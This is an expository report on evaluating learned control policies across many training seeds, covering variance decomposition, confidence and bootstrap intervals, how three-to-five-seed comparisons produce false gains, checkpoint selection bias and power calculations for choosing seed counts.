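# Evaluating learned control policies over many training seeds with bootstrap intervals, and how results from few seeds mislead

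## What a score for a learned controller measures

A learned control policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that chooses an action at each step from what it observes. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the policy, usually in a simulator, assigns a numerical reward to what happens, and adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. Chance affects training at many points, so two runs of the same program with different random numbers produce different policies, and one may walk well while the other falls over. A policy's test score therefore depends on the quality of the training method, on chance in that training run, and on chance in the test.

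### The control loop

For example, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, damaged one of its legs, and measured how well further training restored the walk (*Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*). The robot is Ant-v5, from Gymnasium, a collection of simulated test environments. It has a torso, four two-part legs and eight motorised hinges (Gymnasium, *Ant*).

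At each step the policy receives an observation and returns an action. In Ant-v5, the observation is a list of 105 numbers, and the action is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hinges. The simulator applies the torques, computes the next state of the body, and returns a new observation and a reward. Each action affects the next state, so if the body stumbles, the policy has to continue from that posture.

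For the preceding version, Ant-v4, Gymnasium lists the parts of the reward. The ant earns 1 for every step on which its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for large torques and, optionally, another for hard contacts. By default an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or until the torso leaves that range. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode of T steps:

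G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Very different behaviours can earn the same return. Ignoring penalties, an ant that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000, and so does an ant that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps.

Training algorithms often maximise the discounted return rather than the plain sum of rewards. In the discounted return, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises treating this discount as a setting of the algorithm when the task itself has none, and reporting the plain sum.

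Schoepp and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, all to the ant's right rear leg, one of the two that push it forward. In the first version they restricted the hip to 10 degrees of travel, and in the second they restricted the ankle to 5 degrees. In the third they cut the lower leg to half its length, and in the fourth they broke it at the same place but left the loose half hanging from a free joint. They then continued training on the damaged robot, pausing at fixed intervals to run the current policy for 10 test episodes. The average return over those episodes is the score of one checkpoint, which is the policy's saved weights at that moment of training.

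*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why returns from training measure something different from returns in separate test episodes. During training, the algorithm adds random variation to the actions to explore, and because the weights keep changing, an average over recent episodes blends several policies. Pausing to run test episodes takes more computation than reusing the training returns, but the test returns come from the evaluated policy alone.

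### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) identified the sources of randomness in training and gave each one its own seeded generator. Most experiments use a single training seed to set all of these generators and a separate evaluation seed for the test.

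| Source of randomness | Training seed | Evaluation seed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the network | Fixes it | No effect |
| Exploration (random variation in the actions during training) | Fixes it | No effect |
| Order of the data used for weight updates | Fixes it | No effect |
| Simulator randomness during training | Fixes it, if the program passes the seed to the simulator | No effect |
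| Starting states and simulator noise in test episodes | No effect, if the test has its own generator | Fixes it |
| Rounding and order of operations in the hardware | Does not fix it | Does not fix it |

The last row matters because learning systems amplify small differences. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. A slightly different early experience leads to a slightly different policy, which gathers different experience, and the two runs drift apart. According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, from the documentation of the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, the same hardware and simulator version give identical results for rigid, jointed bodies. Rounding can still differ between machines, and changing physical parameters during a run can alter the order of operations on the graphics processor. The neural-network library PyTorch does not guarantee identical results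 across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026). Physical robots add disturbances that no seed controls, such as the sensor delays listed in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

That survey recommends presetting the seeds to reduce the randomness of reported experiments. This helps researchers find bugs and repeat an experiment exactly, which Nagarajan and colleagues call replicability. It doesn't make the results more general, because thirty runs with the same seed on a fully deterministic set-up produce the same policy each time.

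Evaluation seeds are simpler. The ant begins each episode in the same standing posture, with a little random noise added to its positions and velocities. Gymnasium's reset command accepts a seed that fixes this noise. A later reset without a seed continues the existing random sequence, so the tester has to reset with the same seed before evaluating each policy to give them the same starting states.

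Training two methods with the same seed does not make the resulting policies a matched pair. In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) trained ten policies under each of several robot-control set-ups, using training seeds 0 to 9 each time, and tested all of them with a separate seed, 900. They note that the repeated seed labels do not create common random streams across the set-ups, and they treat the policies as independent samples.

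### "This checkpoint is better" and "this method is better"

The statement that policy A beats policy B may mean that one particular set of weights outperforms another, or that the method behind A tends to produce better policies than the method behind B. The second is a claim about the method-level effect, which is the average difference between two training methods over all the runs they could produce.

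Patterson and colleagues compare a single trained policy to one rat in a maze, and the algorithm, with all its settings chosen, to the rat's breed. Watching one rat is not enough to describe the breed, however often it runs the maze. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) expresses the same idea formally by treating an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each training run as one draw from it.

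A claim about checkpoints needs many test episodes because the same policy earns different returns from one episode to the next, as Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) stress in *Beyond Expected Return*. Running two checkpoints for a thousand episodes each, from the same starting states, gives very good evidence of which is better. Such a claim is also what matters to an engineer about to load one set of weights into one robot. A researcher who keeps the best of 30 checkpoints by test return has partly selected for lucky episodes, and needs new ones to measure how good that checkpoint is. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates the final evaluation of the frozen result from both training and validation (where researchers make their choices).

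A claim about methods needs many training runs of each method, every run with its own training seed. More test episodes cannot stand in for them, and a short derivation by Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, shows why. Write r_ij for the return of the policy from run i in test episode j. Let μ_i be the average return of that policy over endlessly many episodes, and μ the average of μ_i over endlessly many runs. Each return then splits into three parts:

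r_ij = μ + (μ_i − μ) + (r_ij − μ_i)

The first bracket is the luck of the training run and the second is the luck of the episode. Suppose that the runs are independent of one another, and that the episodes of any one policy are too. The average over R runs with S episodes each then has the variance

Var(score) = σ²_run / R + σ²_episode / (R × S)

where σ²_run is the variance of the first bracket and σ²_episode that of the second, averaged over runs. Raising S shrinks only the second term. With R = 1, the first term keeps its full size after a thousand episodes or a million.

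On a simulated walking task, Bjorck and colleagues estimated σ²_run at about 80,000 and σ²_episode at about 1,900. These figures are only illustrative, because they chose tasks with high variability and based the estimates on ten runs.

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard deviation of the score as an estimate for the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 283.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 282.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 51.7 |

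Three hundred episodes spread over 30 runs give a far more precise estimate than a thousand episodes on one run. Adding episodes to a single run does help somewhat on a reaching task from the same study, where the episode variance was five times the run variance. Going from 10 episodes to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation from about 230 to 188. More episodes cannot bring it below about 188, because that much comes from variation between runs.

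Estimating the variation between training runs takes at least two runs, however many episodes each one is tested on. The spread among a thousand walking episodes of one typical checkpoint would suggest a margin of error of about 3 points of return. That margin is correct for the checkpoint, but the uncertainty for the method is roughly two hundred times larger.

There can therefore be far fewer independent runs than results. Sangwan and Zhang tested each policy in 128 simulated environments but counted ten samples per condition, because the environments "are not training replicates". *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) compares controllers for a damaged six-legged robot on 108 matched tasks. In the arm without adaptation, 36 deterministic results each appear three times, once per seed, and Kim notes that these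 are not 108 independent runs.

### Adaptation, preferences and two kinds of evaluation

An adaptation method changes an already trained policy, before or during use, to suit new conditions or wishes. In the ant experiments, the method is further training after the damage, and the variants differ in whether the robot keeps or discards its old weights and its stored experience. The baseline discards both, so the robot learns from scratch on the damaged body. Kim's procedure instead tests gaits from a pool of 24 in trials of under a second, without returning the robot to its starting position between trials, and then selects one. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a policy for a 68 kg quadruped in advance to cope with a joint that suddenly loses power. This report calls this a robust policy because no separate procedure changes it after the failure.

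With adaptation, the distinction between checkpoints and methods applies to both the initial training and the adaptation. If a researcher adapts one trained walker with 30 seeds, the results describe adaptation of that walker only. To learn how the method works on walkers in general, the researcher also has to train new ones.

The new conditions may also be a person's preferences. A preference label records a person's judgment of which of two pieces of behaviour is better, such as which of two short clips shows the limping ant walking better. A reward model is a network trained on many such labels to score behaviour, and its score can replace the hand-written reward when the policy trains further.

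Offline evaluation scores a policy, a model or a training signal on stored data, without letting the policy act. For a reward model, this could mean checking how often it ranks two stored clips the way a person did. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, so its actions determine the states it reaches next. The ant's 10 test episodes are closed-loop. Stored clips do not change in response to the new policy's actions, so good offline scores do not guarantee that the ant will walk well.

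### What a 95% confidence interval means

Even 30 training runs are a sample, and another 30 would give a somewhat different average. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample to express this uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as the mean return of a method or the method-level effect. Schoepp and colleagues used the classical formula, which Patterson and colleagues give as

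mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier from a standard table. The multiplier is 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten, and close to 1.96 for very many. The formula assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. A bootstrap interval does not need that assumption. It is made by resampling the observed results with replacement and recomputing the statistic many times.

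Suppose that such a calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 700 points of return for the advantage of one method over another. If many teams repeated the whole experiment with fresh training seeds, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true advantage, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation held. This doesn't mean that the true advantage has a 95% chance of lying between 100 and 700 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* rejects that reading because the true value is either inside the interval or outside it. To attach a probability to one particular interval, an analyst must also assume in advance how plausible the various effect sizes are, which leads to a Bayesian credible interval. The misreading is common even among people with long careers and advanced education, according to the systematic review *Inferences of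 p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

The interval also doesn't show where 95% of the trained policies fall. For that, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which is meant to capture a stated share of all the policies a method produces. With more runs, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval settles at the real spread between policies. A team can therefore know its method's average return to within a few points and still get a policy that performs badly from the next training run.

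## How few seeds produce gains that are not there

Published studies rarely use thirty training runs per method. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, put the usual number at three to ten per task. Researchers do so few because training takes so much computation. Five runs on each of the fifty-odd Atari games in a standard benchmark take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. With so few runs, there are several ways chance can make a useless method look good.

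### Three wins out of three

Suppose a team invents an adaptation method for the damaged ant, and the method has no effect. The team adapts three policies with it and three without it, pairs them by seed and compares the returns. The method is equally likely to win or lose each pair, so it has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5% chance of winning all three, which would look like a consistent gain in a table.

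Most teams try more than one idea before they publish. If ten independent variants are all useless, the probability that at least one of them wins on every seed is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

| Paired seeds | One useless variant wins on every seed | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures assume that each variant has its own baseline runs. In practice a team usually compares all ten variants with the same three baseline runs, so the comparisons are not independent. The chance of at least one clean sweep then falls to about 51%, but sweeps tend to occur together, because one poor set of baseline runs makes several useless variants look good at once.

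A gain seen with one seed can become a loss with others, as an example from outside control shows. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a language model further on the majority vote among its own answers. With seed 0, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost 11 that it had solved before, which would have been reported as an improvement if no other seeds had been run. On the same problems, the runs with seeds 1 and 2 learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24, for net losses of 10 and 6.

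### One algorithm that looked like two

The best-known demonstration comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a common algorithm for learning control policies, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All ten runs had the same settings and differed only in the training seed. Henderson and colleagues then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average learning curve of each group. The curves looked like the work of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups really come from the same source.)

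Henderson and colleagues describe those two numbers as an average over the whole of training, so they don't come from a single test on ten final scores. In such a test, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the split with the five best runs on one side will nearly always look like results from two different algorithms. So the experiment shows that a badly misleading split can happen, but not how often.

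*How Many Random Seeds?* reports how often such false gains occur. It starts with a similar example, again on HalfCheetah, comparing five runs of an implementation of an algorithm called DDPG with five more runs of the same code. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points of return. By the usual standards, both results count as a significant gain.

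To find out how often this happens, the researchers took 42 runs of a single algorithm, drew two groups from them at random, tested for a difference, and repeated the draw many times. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false alarm. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave one about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5%. The researchers advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

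The bootstrap does even worse with three runs. Each resample draws three values with replacement from the three paired differences. There are 27 equally likely ways to do this, and one of them gives three copies of the smallest difference. That is 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the largest difference, so the interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest and excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. With a useless method this happens one time in four, and one time in eight the result looks like a gain. Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when they drew sets of three runs from a pool of 200, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the pool's value less than 95% of the time.

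### Error bars that are tight by luck

With few seeds, the length of an error bar is itself a poor estimate, because it comes from the same few runs as the scores being compared. Short bars that are far apart are therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than readers often assume.

Suppose the scores of a method follow a bell curve with true standard deviation σ, and let s be the standard deviation computed from three runs. The ratio s²/σ² then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so

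P(s < σ/2) = 1 − e^(−1/4) ≈ 0.22

With three runs, the measured spread is less than half the real one in more than one experiment in five. This happens in 9% of experiments with five runs and about 1% with ten. Small samples also understate the spread on average, by 11% with three runs and 6% with five.

The classical interval allows for this with its large multiplier, 4.303 for three runs. Many charts omit the multiplier and show a band of one standard error (s/√n) on either side of the mean. With three runs, this band contains the true mean only 58% of the time. Widening it to 1.96 standard errors raises this to 81%, still well short of 95%.

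Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how intervals narrow as seeds are added. CRAX is a set of simulated tasks in which a policy must earn reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit. It runs fast enough on a graphics processor that they could train eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, half the width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly from there.

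Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they use ten in most of their own experiments. Five seeds seem too few for comparing methods. If two methods have similar means and each five-seed interval extends 22% either way, the interval for their difference extends about 31% (22% × √2), so five seeds could not confirm a gain of 20%.

On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. These were Reacher Reach, where a two-link arm moves to a target past hazards, and Point Push, where a small robot pushes a block to a goal. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, while the next 17 varied more. If scores are normally distributed and the interval is computed with the classical formula, an interval from three runs should be narrower than one from 20 only about 3% or 4% of the time.

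Rare failures would produce the pattern much more easily. If one run in ten fails to learn the task, a set of three runs contains no failures 73% of the time, and a set of 20 only 12% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues report that the agent occasionally learns nothing useful on the hardest tasks. The intervals on those tasks are still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, while on the two easiest navigation tasks they fall to about 5% with ten.

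### Runs that either work or fail

When each training run either solves the task or fails completely, the average return mostly reflects how many runs happened to succeed. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *RLDiscover*. They had a language model rewrite the code of reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best policies. One of their tasks is MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each step subtracts one point from the return and an episode stops after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means the car never got out.

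In an early test with three seeds, the winning program averaged −178.6. With ten seeds, the same program averaged −144.9. Eight of the ten runs solved the task, with an average return of about −131, and the other two failed at exactly −200. The early test had simply caught two failures in three runs. If the true success rate is 80%, the possible results of a three-seed test look like this:

| Runs that solve the task | Average return | Probability |
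|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | −131 | 51% |
| 2 of 3 | −154 | 38% |
| 1 of 3 | −177 | 10% |
| 0 of 3 | −200 | 1% |

If two identical methods each succeed 80% of the time and are run three times each, their numbers of successes will differ in 58% of comparisons. The "new" method will therefore come out ahead in 29% of comparisons, by at least 33 percentage points.

In the MountainCar case, the small sample hid most of a real gain. The original algorithm returned −200 on all ten seeds, and eight successes against none would occur by luck in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Elsewhere in the same study, small samples make gains look more certain than they are. On a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, the rewritten algorithm raised the average return by 167%. That figure comes from two successes in three runs, against one in three for the baseline. If both methods had a 50% chance of success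 on each run, the new one would still get more successes than the old in about a third of such experiments.

The ratio is even larger on a pick-and-place task, where the average return is 141 times the baseline's. That average comes from three runs, which returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Li and colleagues report every seed's return and warn that on both arm tasks the search has found a solution that only "sometimes trains". That description is fair, and readers could not have reached it from the averages alone.

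Tests on physical robots add their own noise to the variation between training seeds. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained policies to imitate a human operator who steered a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket. One of the methods was Diffusion Policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a short sequence of actions. Cowling trained it with two seeds on each set of demonstrations and tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

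| Demonstrations | Seed 1 | Seed 3 | Seed 3, same checkpoint tested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 200 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A researcher who trained only seed 1 would conclude that doubling the data had halved the success rate, while one who saw only the first test of seed 3 would conclude that more data had made a failing policy work.

Across 12 pairs of repeated tests, Cowling found that the same checkpoint's results differed by an average of two successes in ten. At 100 demonstrations, the gap between the seeds remains after retesting, with six successes in ten against none in twenty, so training luck explains it. At 200 demonstrations, seed 3 drops to nine successes in twenty after retesting. Seed 1 had three in ten, and ten episodes are too few to distinguish the two rates, so much of the apparent reversal is test noise.

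For another method in the study, a pretrained model called SmolVLA, the seeds differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all. With 200 demonstrations, the four policies failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten episodes. Cowling found no clear difference between the policies in the episodes where the arm did move.

### Choosing the best variant or checkpoint

Picking the best of several variants inflates its score, even when every score is reported accurately. Suppose a team tests several equally good variants, and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ between runs. The variant with the highest average is the one that had the luckiest runs. The table shows how far its average is expected to exceed the true mean, in units of σ.

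| Equally good variants | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

On the simulated walking task of Bjorck and colleagues, σ was about 283 points of return. If ten identical variants were each trained three times, the best average would therefore exceed the true mean by about 250 points. With thirty runs each, the excess would still be about 80 points. Training the winner again with new seeds and reporting only those runs removes this bias.

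Li and colleagues screened about 230 candidate programs per task in short training runs, trained the five best at full length with three seeds, and picked the top one. They then retrained the winners on nine tasks. The new score was lower on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071, and higher on the other two. On this scale, 1 is roughly a top score for the task.

If drops and rises were equally likely, seven or more drops in nine would occur 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence, though the arithmetic does predict drops. The drops are also small, possibly because the candidates really differed in quality, so luck had less effect on which one was chosen. Another possible reason is that, except on MountainCar, the evaluation protocol used the same three seed numbers both times, so some of the original luck could have carried over.

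Checkpoints within one run pose the same problem, and the inflation can favour one method over another. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares a new method with variants of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Over the last 20 checkpoints of a typical DQN run, the standard deviation of the test return was between 5 and 21 points, depending on the variant and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the new method.

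The best of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above their mean. Reporting the best late checkpoint could therefore add about 10 to 39 points to DQN's score and about one point to the other algorithm's. The actual increases would be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, and a checkpoint may also score highest because it really is better. Still, reporting the best checkpoint favours algorithms that train unstably. The study avoids this by averaging each run's last checkpoints.

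Henderson and colleagues criticized some papers in 2017 for averaging only the best few of their training runs. Selecting the lucky runs this way overstates how well a method usually performs.

### What 100 runs did to published Atari rankings

Agarwal and colleagues checked how much of this appeared in published work. They chose Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 video games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The team trained five well-known algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game.

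Each run's score was its average return over 100 test episodes after training, rescaled so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. The usual summary on this benchmark is the median of the 26 game scores. To see what a small study would have reported, they drew a small set from the 100 runs, with replacement, and recomputed the median, repeating this 100,000 times.

The medians varied so much from one draw to the next that several published figures were far above or below what the algorithm achieves on average. The published scores, from five runs each, placed OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with itself, using two separate sets of runs. Even with 100 runs in each set, the two could appear to differ by up to 20%.

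Small samples also biased the median. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of its average lead over DrQ. They estimate that the median needs 50 to 100 runs to stabilize on this benchmark, although the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) needs fewer.

CURL's published result was misleading for a different reason. It was based on 20 runs, more than any of the others, but it used a maximum over scores, while the others used performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, DER scored far above the figures published for CURL. When they scored both at the end of training, the evidence strongly favoured DER, so the published comparison had ranked the two in the wrong order despite CURL's 20 seeds. Much of the reported lead of a sixth algorithm, SUNRISE, also came from a protocol of this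 kind.

### When three seeds are enough

Three seeds can be enough to establish a gain if it is large and the runs differ little. *RE-0* (2026) trained agents that control a robot by writing code, with three training seeds per task. On a task called restack, the original model succeeded in 4 of 50 episodes and the three retrained models in 31, 44 and 36, a difference too large to plausibly be explained by seed luck.

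*PolicyLong* (2026), on training language models to handle long texts, reports a smaller but equally clear gain. The new method scored 1.67 points higher on average over three seed-matched pairs, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. The spread between runs of the same method was at most 0.16 points, about a tenth of the gain.

The reply has a limit, because researchers cannot tell from a single run which kind of task they have. On spill, another *RE-0* task, the original model succeeded in 34 of 50 episodes and the first retrained model succeeded in all 50. A test on those episodes alone would give a p-value below 0.00001. The models retrained with the next two seeds succeeded in 33 episodes each, no better than the original.

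Similarly, the effect studied in *Why2Speak* (2026) was statistically significant within every run, but under one training objective its sign differed across three seeds (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110).

A reader judging a gain from three seeds can start with the individual returns. If every new run beats every baseline run, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because it happens by chance one time in 20 when the new method has no effect. The size of the gap relative to the spread between seeds is more informative.

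Li and colleagues' results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, pass this check. The standard version of PPO, another common training algorithm, scored 2,128, 1,510 and 2,122, and the rewritten version scored 3,575, 3,444 and 3,557. The average gain is about 1,600 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 700 to 2,500 even using the cautious multiplier of 4.303.

Three runs may agree by luck, so the estimate of their spread then needs support from other runs. A long record of earlier baseline runs on the same task helps only partly, because the new method may have a different spread. On the same Hopper task, the rewritten version of a third algorithm, SAC, returned 3,257, 1,571 and 3,514, so Hopper is evidently not a low-variance task for every method.

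Occasional failures are hard to rule out with few seeds. For a method that succeeded on all 50 training seeds, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that the next run succeeds. The same formula gives 44% to 100% for three successes in three seeds. That may be enough for an engineer who can train several policies and keep the best, but not for someone who needs the next run to work.

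A gain measured on three seeds can be taken at face value if the team fixed the variant, the checkpoint rule and the number of runs beforehand, or if the three seeds are fresh runs of a variant chosen on other seeds. The gain must also be large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that when the standard deviation between runs is five percentage points, detecting a gain of five points takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99.

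## Choosing the number of seeds and designing the comparison

The figures of 16 and 99 runs in *What Broke & Why* match a standard power calculation. Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A team that calculates power before training can tell whether it has planned enough seeds to detect the gain it hopes for.

### What a given number of seeds can detect

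Suppose a team trains n policies with each of two methods, all with independent seeds, and the returns vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

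n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² / d²

Here n is the number of training runs for each method. α is the false-alarm rate, the chance of reporting a difference between two methods when there is none. β is the chance of missing a real difference, so the power is 1 − β. z_α/2 and z_β are the points on a standard bell curve with probabilities α/2 and β above them. For α = 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96, and for β = 20%, z_β is 0.84. The effect size d is the true difference between the two methods' average returns, divided by σ.

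With these usual values, n is about 15.7/d². Detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per method, and detecting half that gain takes four times as many.

The formula treats σ as known, but a team with few runs has to estimate it from those runs. The correct calculation therefore uses the t distribution, which makes the smallest detectable effect larger. The table shows the smallest effect that a two-sided 5% test detects with 80% power.

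| Seeds per method | Independent runs, formula above | Independent runs, t distribution | Paired runs, t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The columns for independent runs are in standard deviations of the return. The paired column is in standard deviations of the paired difference, which is the difference between two methods run with the same seed. (For pairs, the simple formula is 2.80/√n, which gives 0.51 at 30 seeds.)

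On the simulated walking task of Bjorck and colleagues, where the standard deviation σ was about 283 points, a comparison with three seeds per method can reliably detect only gains of about 870 points or more. With 30 seeds per method, this minimum falls to about 210 points, and with 100 it falls to about 110. Smaller gains produce a significant result less often. With three seeds per method, a real gain of one standard deviation does so in about 16% of experiments.

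Many published comparisons fall in the top rows of this table. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted the runs in papers from ICML 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 18 papers that used the MuJoCo tasks, which simulate bodies such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, 11 had three to five runs per method and only three had more than ten.

Using thirty seeds is a convention. The smallest detectable effect shrinks smoothly as the number of seeds grows, with no threshold at thirty. Five seeds are roughly enough to detect a gain of two standard deviations, while detecting a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250.

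Rare failures are another reason not to treat 30 seeds as a safe minimum. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs will include no failures about 60% of the time, and its estimates of the average will then be too high and of the spread too small. They found 30 runs enough to estimate the average on that task, but warn that 30 can be too few when the returns are heavily skewed. If one run in 100 fails, a set of 30 will include no failures 74% of the time.

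### Estimating the spread before the experiment

The formula requires a standard deviation before the main experiment has been run, so *How Many Random Seeds?* estimates it from a pilot study. Its worked example compares two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by perturbing the robot's actions and one that explores by perturbing the network's weights.

Five pilot runs of each of two methods averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference were the observed 1,382 points, a comparison with five runs per method would fail to detect it 51% of the time, and one with ten runs per method would fail 19% of the time. The researchers therefore ran each method ten times. The new averages were 3,690 and 5,323 points, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 732 to 2,612.

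That calculation assumes a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction chosen beforehand. A two-sided test would require 13 runs per method, given the same pilot figures.

A small pilot can lead the planner to choose too few runs. For an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, *How Many Random Seeds?* calculates that each method needs 17 runs. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the planner would then choose seven runs, which would detect the effect less than half the time. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs and a final number above what the formula gives. Twenty pilot runs take more compute than the ten-run experiment in the example, so many teams will prefer to use old runs of the baseline, although the new method may have a different spread.

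The pilot's estimate of the gain is even less reliable. In the HalfCheetah example, the classical 95% interval for the pilot difference runs from about −360 to 3,130 points. Planning for the smallest gain that would matter makes more sense. If that gain is 500 points, the pilot's standard deviations imply about 88 runs per method.

### Dividing the budget between training runs and test episodes

With n training runs and m test episodes for each, the variance of a method's average score is again

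Var = s_train²/n + s_episode²/(n m)

where s_train and s_episode are the standard deviations between training runs and between episodes of one policy. Extra runs shrink both terms, but episodes are usually much cheaper, so the best split depends on the price of each.

Suppose one training run costs as much as C test episodes. A budget worth B episodes then pays for n = B/(C + m) runs. Substituting this into the variance and minimising over m gives

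m* = √(C × s_episode² / s_train²)

For example, training for a million steps takes as many simulator steps as 1,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each, so C = 1,000. The table shows different ways to divide a budget of 33,000 episodes. It uses the variances that Bjorck and colleagues estimated for their reaching task, where results varied more between episodes than between runs, and their walking task, where results varied far more between runs.

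| Test episodes per run | Training runs the budget allows | Standard deviation of the score, reaching | Standard deviation of the score, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 81 | 51 |
| 10 | 32 | 41 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 35 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 47 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 109 | 163 |

According to the formula, the best number of episodes per run is about 71 for reaching and five for walking. On the reaching task, going from one episode to 100 more than halves the error. Beyond that, extra episodes barely help even if they don't reduce the amount of training, because with 30 runs, unlimited episodes per run would only lower the standard deviation from 35 to 34. If they do reduce the amount of training, they make the result worse.

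On physical robots, testing can limit an experiment more than training does. A team may be able to train another policy overnight on a computer it already owns, while every test episode takes a person's time. If a training run uses as much of the team's budget as ten test episodes, the best number of episodes on the reaching task drops to about seven per policy, and the team should test more policies with fewer episodes each.

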